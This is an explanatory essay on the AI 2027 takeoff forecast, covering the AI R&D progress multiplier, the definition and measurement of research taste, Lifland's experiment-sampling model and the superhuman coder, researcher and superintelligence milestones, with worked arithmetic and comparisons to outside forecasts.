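# Research taste as a number in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast

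## The takeoff forecast and how it works

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop between mid-2025 and about 2030. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. In March 2027 the systems can do all the coding. By December 2027, in the version where nobody slows down, they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

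Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a highly ranked competitive forecaster, argue for such speed in a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (2025). "Takeoff" means the period between AI that can do important parts of AI research and AI far beyond human ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long a company would take to reach superintelligence if it automated coding in March 2027 and its computing power for training stopped growing at that point. Their median estimate is about one year, with very wide uncertainty. Much of that speed depends on research taste, meaning how much an AI researcher learns from each experiment.

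In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said the team wrote the takeoff forecast late in the project, when moving the story's dates would have meant a lot of rewriting. The forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones somewhat, but it mostly set out reasoning the team already had. So the scenario reaches superintelligence in December 2027, while the forecast's median is April 2028. Kokotajlo and Lifland are uncertain enough about the timing that they consider the two dates nearly equally plausible.

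### Compute, algorithms and the feedback loop

An AI company can improve its models by using more computing power ("compute") or by finding better ways to use the compute it has. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. Kokotajlo and colleagues put it at 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Experiment compute is used for trial runs, in which researchers test a new idea, usually at small scale, before using it in a large training run. At one point in mid-2027, the fictional company OpenBrain uses 25% of its compute for experiments and 6% to run the AI systems that do its research.

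Algorithmic progress is the improvement that comes from better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, through better algorithms or data. Kokotajlo and colleagues also count methods that make new capabilities possible at the same cost, including changes of approach such as the move from game-playing systems to language models.

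Researchers often fold compute and algorithms into one quantity, effective compute. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, gives the example of a model trained with twice the compute, using algorithms that need half as much compute for the same performance. Together, these changes increase effective compute fourfold. METR points out that it is hard to decide when two very different models have "the same performance". Earlier work compared how well models predict text, which misses gains from later stages of training, such as those behind reasoning models. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of recent AI progress to compute and half to algorithms. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes the same even split.

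If AI systems do the research, better algorithms produce more capable AI on the same chips, the more capable AI finds further improvements sooner, and the cycle repeats. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the term "software-driven intelligence explosion" for a vast improvement in capability, over months or a few years, that comes mainly from using compute more efficiently. They concentrate on software because a company can use a new algorithm almost immediately, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to manufacture in quantity.

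This kind of loop does not necessarily speed up. Good ideas become harder to find, and if that happens faster than the AI researchers improve, progress slows down. Experiments and training runs also take time and compute, no matter how good the researcher is. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* examined these obstacles and concluded that an explosion on constant hardware was still plausible, partly because better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient.

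### The progress multiplier

To quantify the loop, Kokotajlo and Lifland use the "AI R&D progress multiplier", which measures how much AI speeds up research. It is the number of weeks it would take, without AI systems newer than 2024, to make the algorithmic progress made in one week with them. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it otherwise would in a week and a half. The AI Futures Project later renamed the quantity "AI software R&D uplift".

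The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the hours researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish, so it can be far smaller than the speed-up in any one task. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder would make writing code about 100 times faster, yet they give that coder a multiplier of only 5.

Several things are outside the definition:

- Growth in compute does not count. Both sides of the comparison may increase their compute only trivially, by around 1%. In the scenario, where compute keeps growing at its normal pace, a multiplier of 10 on algorithms makes AI progress as a whole only about five times faster.
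- The "without AI" side may still use AI in what Kokotajlo and Lifland call a static role, for instance as the subject of an experiment or as a source of training data. It may not use AI to think of experiments, rank them or carry them out.
- The human side of the comparison is a projection of OpenBrain's staff and compute on past trends, whatever company is under study. Otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by dismissing researchers it no longer needed, with no change at all in its AI.

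The multiplier is also relative to the speed of human research. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a training cost that has halved every year under human research. A multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, the AI systems would run into them after about 18 to 37 days.

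### From human years to calendar months

The forecast has four milestones. A superhuman coder (SC) does the coding for AI research as well as the best human coder, but much faster and in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) matches the best human researcher at the entire job of AI research, with the same advantages in speed and number. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is vastly better at that job than any human, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

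For each gap between neighbouring milestones, the calculation goes like this:

1. Estimate the human-only time, that is, how long the company's human researchers would need to cross the gap on a fixed supply of chips if they could not use their new AI to help.
2. Estimate the progress multiplier of the AI at the start of the gap and of the AI at the end.
3. Let the multiplier rise from its starting value to its final value as the work proceeds, and add up the calendar time.

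The human-only time is meant to include the growing difficulty of research, since the humans in the thought experiment face the same unsolved problems as the AI. Lifland told AXRP that this justifies dividing human years by the multiplier, because the two workforces are compared at the same stage of diminishing returns. In his example, a gap of three human years takes three-fifths of a year at a constant multiplier of 5.

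The actual forecast is slightly more elaborate, because the multiplier does not stay constant. Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate it exponentially, so that each equal share of the work raises it by the same factor. Take the gap from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, with 4 years of human-only time and a multiplier that rises from 5 to 25. At a constant 5 the gap would last 0.8 years, and at a constant 25 it would last 0.16. With exponential interpolation the multiplier is about 11 when half the work is done, and the total is

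calendar time = H × (1/m₀ − 1/m₁) ÷ ln(m₁/m₀) = 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.40 years,

where H is the human-only time, m₀ and m₁ are the multipliers at the two ends, and ln is the natural logarithm. That is a little under five months. About 70% of it goes on the first half of the work, while the multiplier is still low, so the result is more sensitive to the early multiplier than to the late one.

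Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for this gap is shorter, at 0.3 years, because they also allow a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, so there is no gap. For the two later gaps, the formula gives 0.30 and 0.16 years, the same as the medians from their simulation.

### The results, and how far to trust them

| Milestone | Median date (80% interval) | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% interval) | Progress multiplier |
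|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | March 2027 (starting assumption) | 15% chance of 0 years; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | – | 2,000 |

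The three median gaps add up to about nine months, but the median for the whole journey is thirteen. Each gap has a small chance of being extremely long, and medians of such lopsided distributions do not simply add. The most extreme figure is the upper end of the last human-only estimate, a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it is probably too high, though they find it at least conceivable that software progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow down dramatically before it reached superintelligence. (They also give 56 years as the upper end of the calendar gap between SAR and SIAR. This does not fit their own date of 2034, and the formula gives about six years, so 5.6 is probably what they meant.)

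The intervals are wide, but they omit important uncertainty about the multipliers. The simulation varies the human-only times but keeps the multipliers at 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 in every run. Varying them too would widen the intervals further. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this omission among the forecast's limitations, along with the absence of any growth in compute. A real company would keep buying chips and would presumably move faster than the simulation.

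Outside forecasters gave slower medians. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked four professionals from the forecasting company FutureSearch about the first gap, and their combined median was 0.55 years. Three of them also estimated the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher. They thought it would take humans 11.5 years, less than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, but expected it to last one calendar year instead of 0.3. These estimates imply an average speed-up of around 12, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland have the multiplier rising from 25 to 250 over the same step. At Kokotajlo and Lifland's multipliers, 11.5 years of human research would take about two months. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about how much AI accelerates research, and little about how much research is needed.

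The takeoff forecast assumes a starting date of March 2027, which Kokotajlo and Lifland took from the scenario. The companion piece, the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), has 2027 as one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder in all its model-based forecasts, but the most likely year can be much earlier than the median when the distribution has a long tail. Lifland's own median in April 2025 was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Kokotajlo and colleagues say that a later superhuman coder would also lengthen their one-year takeoff forecast, because difficulty in reaching the first milestone is evidence that the others will be difficult to reach.

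In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and involves high levels of uncertainty". They consider such judgment unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The multipliers draw partly on small surveys of AI researchers. The human-only times began as Kokotajlo's ideas, which Lifland roughly extrapolated to the later milestones. Lifland told AXRP that these times were probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know even how to ask the question. The warning coincided with the release of a replacement that allows compute to grow, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

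The result depends heavily on the multipliers. The median human-only times add up to 118 years of work, which would take nearly 24 calendar years at a constant multiplier of 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast about one year only because they expect AI to become much better than people at choosing and interpreting experiments. Faster coding alone would soon leave the company waiting for its chips to run experiments.

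## What research taste means in the forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into two activities, experiment implementation and experiment selection. Implementation means coding, running and monitoring experiments. Selection means thinking of experiments, deciding which to run first, and interpreting the results. Research taste is skill at selection. They describe it as basically how fast a researcher learns from experiments. A researcher can learn faster by choosing better experiments or by drawing more correct conclusions from them.

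"Selection" includes thinking done after an experiment as well as before it, so the word is slightly misleading. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new filter for training data helps. Writing the filter, launching the training runs and noticing that one crashed are implementation. Selection includes deciding to try the filter on a small model first, choosing what to compare it with, judging whether a 1% improvement is more than noise, and deciding whether the idea deserves a larger test.

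Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to automate implementation first. Coding data is plentiful, and companies can generate more of it because code is easier to check than a choice of experiment. AI 2027 follows this order. In January 2027, OpenBrain's newest AI is almost as good as the top human experts at engineering, but its research taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile scientist at the company.

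### The unit

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure research taste by its results, so a researcher with ten times the taste needs a tenth of the experimental resources to make the same algorithmic progress. If one team needs 1,000 hours of chip time for experiments to find an improvement, a team with ten times its taste needs 100 hours to find the same one.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also apply the unit in the other direction. If an AI can select experiments that are N times as valuable, they multiply the progress multiplier by N, regardless of the rest of the research process. This is part of their answer to an objection based on Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a job that aren't sped up limit how fast the whole job can go. According to the objection, if implementation takes half of researchers' time and AI does nothing to speed it up, research can never go more than twice as fast. They reply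 that this only holds if the researchers keep running the same experiments. An AI that codes no faster than before but picks experiments five times as valuable would still make research about five times faster.

The two uses of the unit agree only if "a tenth of the resources" means a tenth of the time. If it means a tenth of the chips, the speedup could be much smaller. Suppose that ten times as many chips would only double a company's speed, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A team that could do the usual work with a tenth of the chips would then be only about twice as fast with all of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of AI models' taste, avoids the ambiguity by fixing the hardware, so twice the taste means the same result in half the time on the same chip. Kokotajlo and Lifland do not make this distinction, but their arithmetic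 requires the more demanding definition, a tenth of the time.

### What taste is not

The forecast defines research taste separately from coding skill. A superhuman coder can run an experiment quickly and without bugs, but the company learns nothing if the experiment was pointless.

Thinking speed is harder to separate from taste. A researcher who thinks 30 times faster reaches each decision sooner, but the decision is no better and the training run takes just as long. But the researcher could use the extra time to consider each decision more carefully. Oliver Sourbut's essay *You can't skip exploration* treats this kind of reasoning and taste as two separate inputs to the choice of experiment. Sourbut adds that even the fastest and best reasoner in the world, with everyone else's general knowledge combined, would have to run experiments to discover anything new.

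More researchers can write and supervise more experiments in parallel, as long as there are chips to run them on. This alone doesn't make each experiment more valuable, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think a larger workforce can also improve research taste. Their list of what a superhuman AI researcher would add to a company includes "improved research taste via quantity" as well as "via quality". They reason that a very large workforce can put far more thought into designing each experiment, analysing its results and deciding what to do next. In the forecast, many researchers can therefore make up for mediocre judgement to some extent.

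Knowledge of the field helps a researcher avoid repeating what others have tried. But two people who have read the same papers can still disagree about which experiment to run next, and one of them can be right much more often. Sourbut thinks the ability to choose experiments well comes mostly from experience in the particular field, and that only some broad habits, such as open-mindedness and planning for novelty, carry over to other fields.

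Whether research taste includes choosing which problem to work on is the least settled part of its definition. In the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues use "research taste" for deciding what to study next, deciding what experiments to run, and having inklings of new paradigms. They put the design of experiments under "research engineering" instead. Jaffe and Sherburn count problem choice as part of taste, but their benchmark supplies the problem and tests only the design and interpretation of experiments. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post about an early benchmark called TastyBench, separates strategic taste (which mountain to climb) from tactical taste (how to climb it).

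The takeoff forecast measures research taste as algorithmic progress per unit of experimental resources, and this measure is a better guide to what the term means there than any of these definitions. Excellent experiments on an unimportant problem produce little progress, so problem choice affects the number, even though it is a different skill from choosing experiments for a given problem.

### Two hard cases

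A researcher might find a fault in an experiment before it runs. If the fault would have crashed the program, fixing it is implementation. But if the experiment compares a carefully tuned new training method with an untuned old one, the result would be misleading even if the code were perfect. Fixing the comparison changes what the company learns from the same amount of compute, so it counts as taste if taste is described as "how fast you learn".

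Kokotajlo and Lifland are not consistent about this. They credit the superhuman coder with removing confounders from experiments (differences, like the uneven tuning, that could explain a result by themselves) because it can write so much more code. But in their list of what the superhuman researcher adds, they count debugging experiment designs separately from the two items for taste. They multiply all these factors, so they may count the same improvement more than once.

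The other case is a researcher who picks the right problem and then runs poor experiments on it. Suppose progress on this problem is worth five times as much as progress on a typical one, but the experiments teach a fifth as much as a typical researcher's would. The two effects cancel, so the researcher has exactly average taste, as does a colleague who picks typical problems and runs typical experiments. If the first researcher chose the problems and the colleague chose the experiments, their work would be worth five times as much as what either does alone. A manager couldn't predict this from their individual scores.

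### Lifland's sampling model

The takeoff forecast contains no mechanism that explains why better taste produces more progress. Lifland had written a simulation with such a mechanism in early 2024, and *Pseudocode for the model* sets out how it works:

1. The simulation creates a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each one has its own times for design, programming, running and analysis, and its own expected gain in algorithmic efficiency. Lifland drew all these values from lognormal distributions, in which most values are modest and a few are very large.
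2. Ten research teams work through the pool, each with up to three experiments running at once.
3. When a team can start a new experiment, it draws T experiments at random from the pool and runs the best of them. T is the team's taste.
4. When the experiment finishes, its gain improves the company's algorithms. The AI becomes more capable, which shortens every stage of later experiments except the running time.

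"Best" in the third step means the highest gain relative to the time the team must itself spend, so a quick experiment with a modest gain can beat a slow one with a large gain. A team with a taste of 1 takes whatever experiment it draws, while a team with a taste of 100 compares a hundred options first. Lifland had not yet let taste vary between teams, and listed this as a potentially important addition. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the approach had some promise but did not find time to explore it in detail for the forecast.

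T is the number of options a team compares, whereas the forecast's unit of taste measures progress. Converting between the two requires knowing how much better the best of T experiments is than an average one, which depends on how widely the values of experiments vary.

The table shows the expected value of the best option as a multiple of the average experiment's value, for three possible distributions. It doesn't account for differences in how long experiments take.

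| Options compared (T) | Normal | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 17 | 28 |

In the normal case, the familiar bell curve, the best of 10, 100 and 1,000 draws lies about 1.5, 2.5 and 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The table assumes a standard deviation of half the mean. In the lognormal case, the natural logarithm of an experiment's value has a standard deviation of 1. The Pareto case has an index of 2, which means that the share of experiments worth more than some amount x falls in proportion to 1/x². Exceptional experiments are rare there, but they are so much better than the rest that a long search pays off. For large T, the best option is worth about

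½ × √(πT) ≈ 0.89 × √T

times the average, so comparing a hundred times as many options makes the chosen experiment ten times as valuable.

Going from 10 options to 1,000 therefore multiplies progress per experiment by about 1.5 in the normal case, 5 in the lognormal case and 10 in the Pareto case. The differences grow at higher levels of taste. In the Pareto case, a team has to compare about 130 options to find an experiment worth ten times the average, and about 13,000 to find one worth a hundred times the average, which is more than Lifland's pool contains. In the normal case, an experiment worth ten times the average would lie 18 standard deviations above the mean, and no realistic amount of searching would find one.

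How much a unit of taste speeds up progress depends on the distribution of experiment values. For AI taste to keep multiplying progress far beyond the human range, there must be rare experiments of very high value that haven't been run yet, and someone must be able to recognise them in advance. The sampling model's assumption about recognition is optimistic, because a team always correctly identifies the best of its T options.

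Real researchers make mistakes about which experiment is best. If the values are again normally distributed, and the errors in a team's estimates vary as much as the true values do, the option that looks best out of 100 is on average only about 1.8 standard deviations better than the mean. A team with perfect judgement would do as well by comparing 16. Sourbut similarly distinguishes between a chef, who has to come up with good recipes, and a food critic, who has to tell which recipes are good. T describes the chef. A larger workforce can easily propose more experiments, but the value of the extra proposals depends on how well someone can judge them, which limits how far "taste via quantity" can go.

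### Whether one number is enough

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, wrote *Summary of the AI Futures Model* after discussing the revised model with its developers. One uncertainty Kwa listed is that coding ability and research taste might be two ends of a continuous spectrum from small-scale to large-scale tasks.

Debugging a program is a series of small experiments in which the programmer guesses at a cause, picks a test that would reveal it, runs the test and interprets the result. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe research similarly, as a large loop made up of smaller loops, which are made up of still smaller ones. They suggest that a great engineer and a great scientist may share general habits, such as noticing when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know.

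If Kwa is right, an AI that learned to handle longer and longer coding tasks would also develop research taste. The gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher would then be smaller than Kokotajlo and Lifland's main case implies. The effect on dates is less clear, because the largest coding tasks would require some taste, so the superhuman coder might arrive later.

The distinction would still be useful if the two skills lay on a continuum. A programmer's test often takes seconds and uses almost no compute, so a bad guess does little harm, while a badly chosen training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the longer feedback loops and the smaller amount of data as reasons why taste is difficult to train. These are differences of degree, as Kwa's suggestion would predict, but they are large and matter most when experiments need a lot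 of compute. The takeoff forecast is about a company that has more coding labour than it can use and too few chips for its experiments. For that company, it is reasonable to treat making compute-heavy decisions as a separate skill.

A more serious problem is that taste has several parts, which may improve at different rates. AI models already show signs of this. Jaffe and Sherburn's best model outperformed their human experts overall, but models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. On *TASTE*, a benchmark that Anthropic published in August 2026, models were still worse than human researchers at judging proposals for AI safety research. The two benchmarks are not directly comparable, since Jaffe and Sherburn used the results of experiments and Anthropic used researchers' opinions of proposals. But that difference may itself affect how fast models improve.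 In the discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators distinguished taste in research whose results are easy to verify from taste in research whose results are not, and expected developers to build benchmarks for the easily verified kind and train models to do well on them by default.

A single number for research taste would be hard to extrapolate if the skills behind it improved at different rates. Suppose taste is the product of problem choice, experiment design and interpretation. If each doubles in a year, taste rises eightfold. If problem choice doesn't improve, taste rises only fourfold, but a benchmark that supplied the problem would give the same score in both cases. Extrapolation would be even harder if strength in one skill could not make up for weakness in another. For example, a company that systematically misread its results would gain little from designing better experiments.

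Who in a company has the taste also matters. The revised model averages the taste of the AIs and all the researchers who have not been replaced by AI. Kwa thought the top 0.3% of people probably contribute more than such an average allows, because they set the direction of everyone else's work. One of the developers replied that a more faithful version would have to track a separate compute budget for every human and AI, which would be pretty complicated. The developer added that the model does not really cover how human and AI taste might complement each other, as the two researchers' taste did in the hard case above.

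AIs with different abilities may pursue different research agendas, but in the forecast's appendix Kokotajlo and Lifland ask readers to reduce such differences "to a single dimension for simplicity". One decent reason to do so is that the calculation depends only on how much more progress a company gets from its experiments, whether the improvement comes from better problems, designs or conclusions. A single number also lets researchers answer a survey question about taste, and it puts people and AI systems on the same scale.

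The main alternative is to express better research as a larger number of parallel workers, as Forethought's model does. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the revised model, calls this a much less natural unit than the quality of taste. The sampling model gives some support to that view. If experiment values are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 proposals is only about 1.5 times as valuable as the best of 10, so extra workers proposing experiments could make up for a small difference in the quality of the proposals but not for a large one. Kokotajlo and Lifland also need a single scale to define their later milestones, since they place the superintelligent researcher at a set distance above the best human.

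## The superhuman and superintelligent AI researcher milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland define each milestone by the AI workforce a company could run, so each definition includes a number of AI agents, a speed and a compute budget as well as a level of skill.

A company has a superhuman coder (SC) when:

- it could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers;
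- each agent, on average, finishes the coding tasks of AI research 30 times faster than the company's best coder; and
- the agents are versatile enough to do the same, on average, for other top coders with complementary skills.

The last condition rules out an AI that matches the best coder in that person's speciality but is weak elsewhere. Speed is measured by the time taken to finish a task, so an AI that writes 30 times faster than a person but has to redo its work twice doesn't qualify. Time spent waiting for experiments doesn't count. One agent may consist of several copies of a model, such as copies that all attempt the same task so the company can keep the best result. As with the progress multiplier, the number of human researchers is a projection that ignores automation.

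In AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, OpenBrain's superhuman coder is Agent-3. The company runs 200,000 copies of it, which do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human coder at 30 times human speed. This implies that OpenBrain would have had about 1,700 human researchers. The AI workforce is equivalent to 1.5 million top coders working at human speed.

Lifland told the AXRP podcast that the SC milestone is reached when a company would be indifferent between having the SC and having its human coders, each copied 30 times, sped up 30-fold and working without AI. This version is slightly easier to meet than the written one, which compares every agent with the best coder.

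A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has to meet the same conditions for the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including choosing experiments. Coding is part of that job, so the SC can't arrive after the SAR. The two could arrive together if coding is the last skill AI masters.

The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in AI 2027 is Agent-4, which appears in September 2027. A single copy running at human speed is already better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. In June, OpenBrain's best researchers no longer write code, but they still contribute taste and planning, which the AIs haven't fully matched. Even so, when a researcher suggests an idea, the AIs often reply that they tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising.

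The takeoff forecast's table puts the scenario's SAR in August, a month earlier. This may be because OpenBrain's progress multiplier has already reached 25 that month, which is the forecast's figure for a SAR. The multiplier rises to about 50 with Agent-4, so Agent-4 would be somewhat past the threshold when it first appears.

### The distance from SAR to SIAR

A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) has the same advantages in speed and number, but its skill is far beyond the best human's. Kokotajlo and Lifland set the distance like this:

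1. Measure each researcher at the company by the value of their labour.
2. Divide the best researcher's value by the median researcher's. For research taste, Kokotajlo and Lifland use a ratio of 3.25, which they took from a small survey.
3. Convert the ratio to a logarithmic scale. A factor of 3.25 is about 1.70 doublings.
4. Double that distance and measure it upwards from the best researcher. The result is 3.40 doublings, or a factor of 3.25² ≈ 10.6.

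A SIAR therefore has about 10.6 times the taste of the best researcher and 34 times that of the median one. These figures depend on measuring the gap between researchers on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, the best researcher is 2.25 units above a median of 1, so adding twice that gap to the best researcher's 3.25 would put the SIAR at 7.75, only 2.4 times the best researcher's taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the logarithm because it fits the spread of researchers' abilities better.

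The definition also contains a second wording, which gives a different answer. It says the distance from the best researcher up to the AI is "2 doublings more" than the distance from the median researcher up to the best. Taken literally, this adds two doublings to the original 1.70, for a total of 3.70, which would make the SIAR 4 × 3.25 = 13 times as good as the best researcher.

If R is the ratio of best to median, the two wordings give R² and 4R. They agree only when R is exactly 4:

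| Best-to-median ratio (R) | SIAR relative to the best researcher, twice the gap in logarithms (R²) | SIAR relative to the best researcher, "2 doublings more" (4R) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3.25 | 10.6 | 13 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6.25 | 39 | 25 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland square 3.25 in their calculations, so they almost certainly meant twice the gap on a logarithmic scale. At 3.25 the discrepancy is 23%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in the forecast.

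The sensitivity to the taste ratio, R, matters more. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland raised his median estimate of R from 3.7 to 4. At a ratio of 4, both wordings put the SIAR at 16 times the best researcher. Measured from the median researcher, the threshold is R³, so it rises from 34 at a ratio of 3.25 to 64 at a ratio of 4, even if no AI's abilities change. Hiring one exceptional researcher would also raise the threshold, because the best researcher would be better while the median stayed the same.

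The definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) extends the rule to every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the AI with the best and the median professional in a whole field, instead of in one company. A company that hires selectively has a better median than its field, so the gap between the best and the median is wider for ASI.

"Every cognitive task" is a strict condition because a single exception would fail it. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project relaxed it to 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It also redefined the "median professional" as the median person among everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, if all of them had trained for the job. Otherwise the standard would depend on how many people enter a profession and how able they are.

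### How much taste the first superhuman coder has

The SC definition doesn't require any particular level of research taste, so the forecasters had to guess it. In the takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the first SC to have the taste of a researcher at about the 25th percentile of the company. In the AI Futures Project's companion timelines forecast, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic put it at the 50th percentile of frontier AI researchers or higher. The estimates may differ partly because the takeoff forecast is closer to Kokotajlo's views than to Lifland's.

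This guess affects how much an SC must still improve to become a SAR. The takeoff forecast fixes the SC's arrival at March 2027, so any extra taste it has at that point brings the SAR closer. If the date weren't fixed, some of this gain would disappear, because developers would need longer to build an SC with better taste.

The difference in taste between the 25th and the 50th percentile is small compared with the distance from either to the best researcher. If taste among 1,700 researchers follows a lognormal distribution and the best has 3.25 times the median's taste, the researcher at the 25th percentile has 79% of the median's taste. An SC at that level would have to improve by a factor of 4.1 to match the best researcher, while one at the median would have to improve by a factor of 3.25. On a logarithmic scale, starting at the median removes only a sixth of the gap between the 25th percentile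 and the best researcher. Starting at the 99th percentile would still leave about a quarter of that gap, because the best of 1,700 people is far ahead of almost everyone else.

Kokotajlo and Lifland suspect that researchers in the lower half of a company are even closer to the median in taste than a lognormal distribution implies, since hiring standards keep weak researchers out. That would make the disagreement between the two forecasts matter even less. The forecast would change, however, if the first SC's taste were already near the top of the range, which the words "or higher" allow.

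An SC with below-average taste could still be more valuable than an average researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland think its engineering is so good that, without any human help on taste, its labour would be worth somewhere between that of the median and the 90th-percentile researcher.

### How broad the job is

The name "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR) suggests a specialist. In the November 2026 post *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger TheZvi wrote that a SAR could "narrowly take over AI research", but also called an AI that fully automates that research a superintelligence. The name fits the first description better, and the definition doesn't specify how much the job of AI research includes.

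Besides running machine-learning experiments, people improving a model build and maintain the training system, collect and filter data, hire others to write examples, test the model for safety, and judge the results. If a company wants its next model to write better fiction, a researcher who can't tell a good story from a bad one will have trouble interpreting the experiments. The same goes for a model meant to understand photographs. On this view, a SAR would have to be superhuman at nearly everything, since researchers must be able to assess every skill the company wants in its next model.

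This goes too far, because human researchers don't meet that standard either. A researcher can improve a model's fiction without being a novelist, by asking readers to rate the stories or by using the enormous amount of existing fiction. For vision, researchers can use test images with known answers. The SAR definition compares an AI with the best human researcher, who routinely relies on such methods.

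But that researcher also has ordinary human eyesight, can read a story and can pick up a new subject from a few examples. Job descriptions don't list these abilities, but an AI might lack them. A SAR therefore seems to need most of the general abilities that people bring to research, including quick learning, but not expertise in every subject its successors will handle.

Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that AI research takes a broad set of abilities that would carry over to other fields. They still expect companies to automate it early, because companies have strong incentives to do so and easy access to the data. They also expect synthetic data to reduce the need for people to supply examples.

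Whether a SAR must be good at most things, or only at AI research, affects the later milestones. For the step from SIAR to ASI, the AI 2027 takeoff forecast adds about half of a SAR-to-SIAR jump to cover the spread from AI research to all other cognitive tasks. A broad SAR will arrive later than a narrow one would, but less of that spread will remain.

### Whether anyone could observe a percentile of taste

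Saying that an AI has 25th-percentile taste requires ranking a company's researchers by how much progress they get from their experiments. But researchers work in teams, choose different problems and have different amounts of compute, and luck also matters a great deal.

Luck could make differences in taste hard to detect. In the lognormal example above, the median researcher has about 27% more taste than the one at the 25th percentile. Suppose the progress from a single project varies as much as the value of an experiment in the previous section's lognormal case, where the natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. By a rough calculation, each researcher would have to complete about 145 comparable projects for the difference between them to reach two standard errors, and few researchers lead that many in a career.

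An AI could attempt the same project hundreds of times from a fresh start, so the main limit is the small number of human results to compare it with. Benchmarks get around this by using small problems with measurable answers. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's model Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on such problems. This is evidence that AI taste had reached the human range, at least where answers are easy to verify. The results don't show what percentile Opus 5 would reach within a company, because nobody knows where those experts would rank among the company's staff.

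A percentile isn't much help for a SIAR, since no human is that good. Comparing the AI directly with the best human researcher would be more practical. Given the same problem and hardware, a SIAR should get the same result in less than a tenth of the time. Someone would still have to identify the best researcher first, and the person with the best record may have been the luckiest.

### How the definition of SAR changed

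When the AI Futures Project replaced the takeoff forecast in December 2025, it made research taste the core of the SAR definition. A SAR placed in a present-day AI company would have to supply as much taste as the company's human researchers would if they were all as skilled as the best of them, using no more than 1% of the company's compute. It would also have to qualify as an automated coder (AC), able to replace all the human coders using 5% of the compute. The compute allowance for coding is larger because companies currently spend more human labour on coding than on choosing experiments.

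The new SAR milestone no longer requires agents to be 30 times as fast or 30 times as numerous. This makes it easier to check, because an evaluator doesn't have to count agents or time them against the best researcher. But separating taste from everything else makes it harder to check in another way, because a company can see its overall progress but can only infer how much came from better experiments and how much from better code.

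The same revision removed the ambiguity about doublings by giving the SIAR an explicit formula. The formula starts with the AI's percentile among an unlimited number of researchers like the company's own, drawn from imaginary parallel Earths, so the percentile could never be observed directly. It then converts the percentile to standard deviations and places the SIAR twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median. If skill is lognormal, this agrees with the earlier definition. In the example of 1,700 researchers, the best is about 3.4 standard deviations above the median, so the SIAR is about 10 above it. Fewer than one researcher in 10²³ would be that good.

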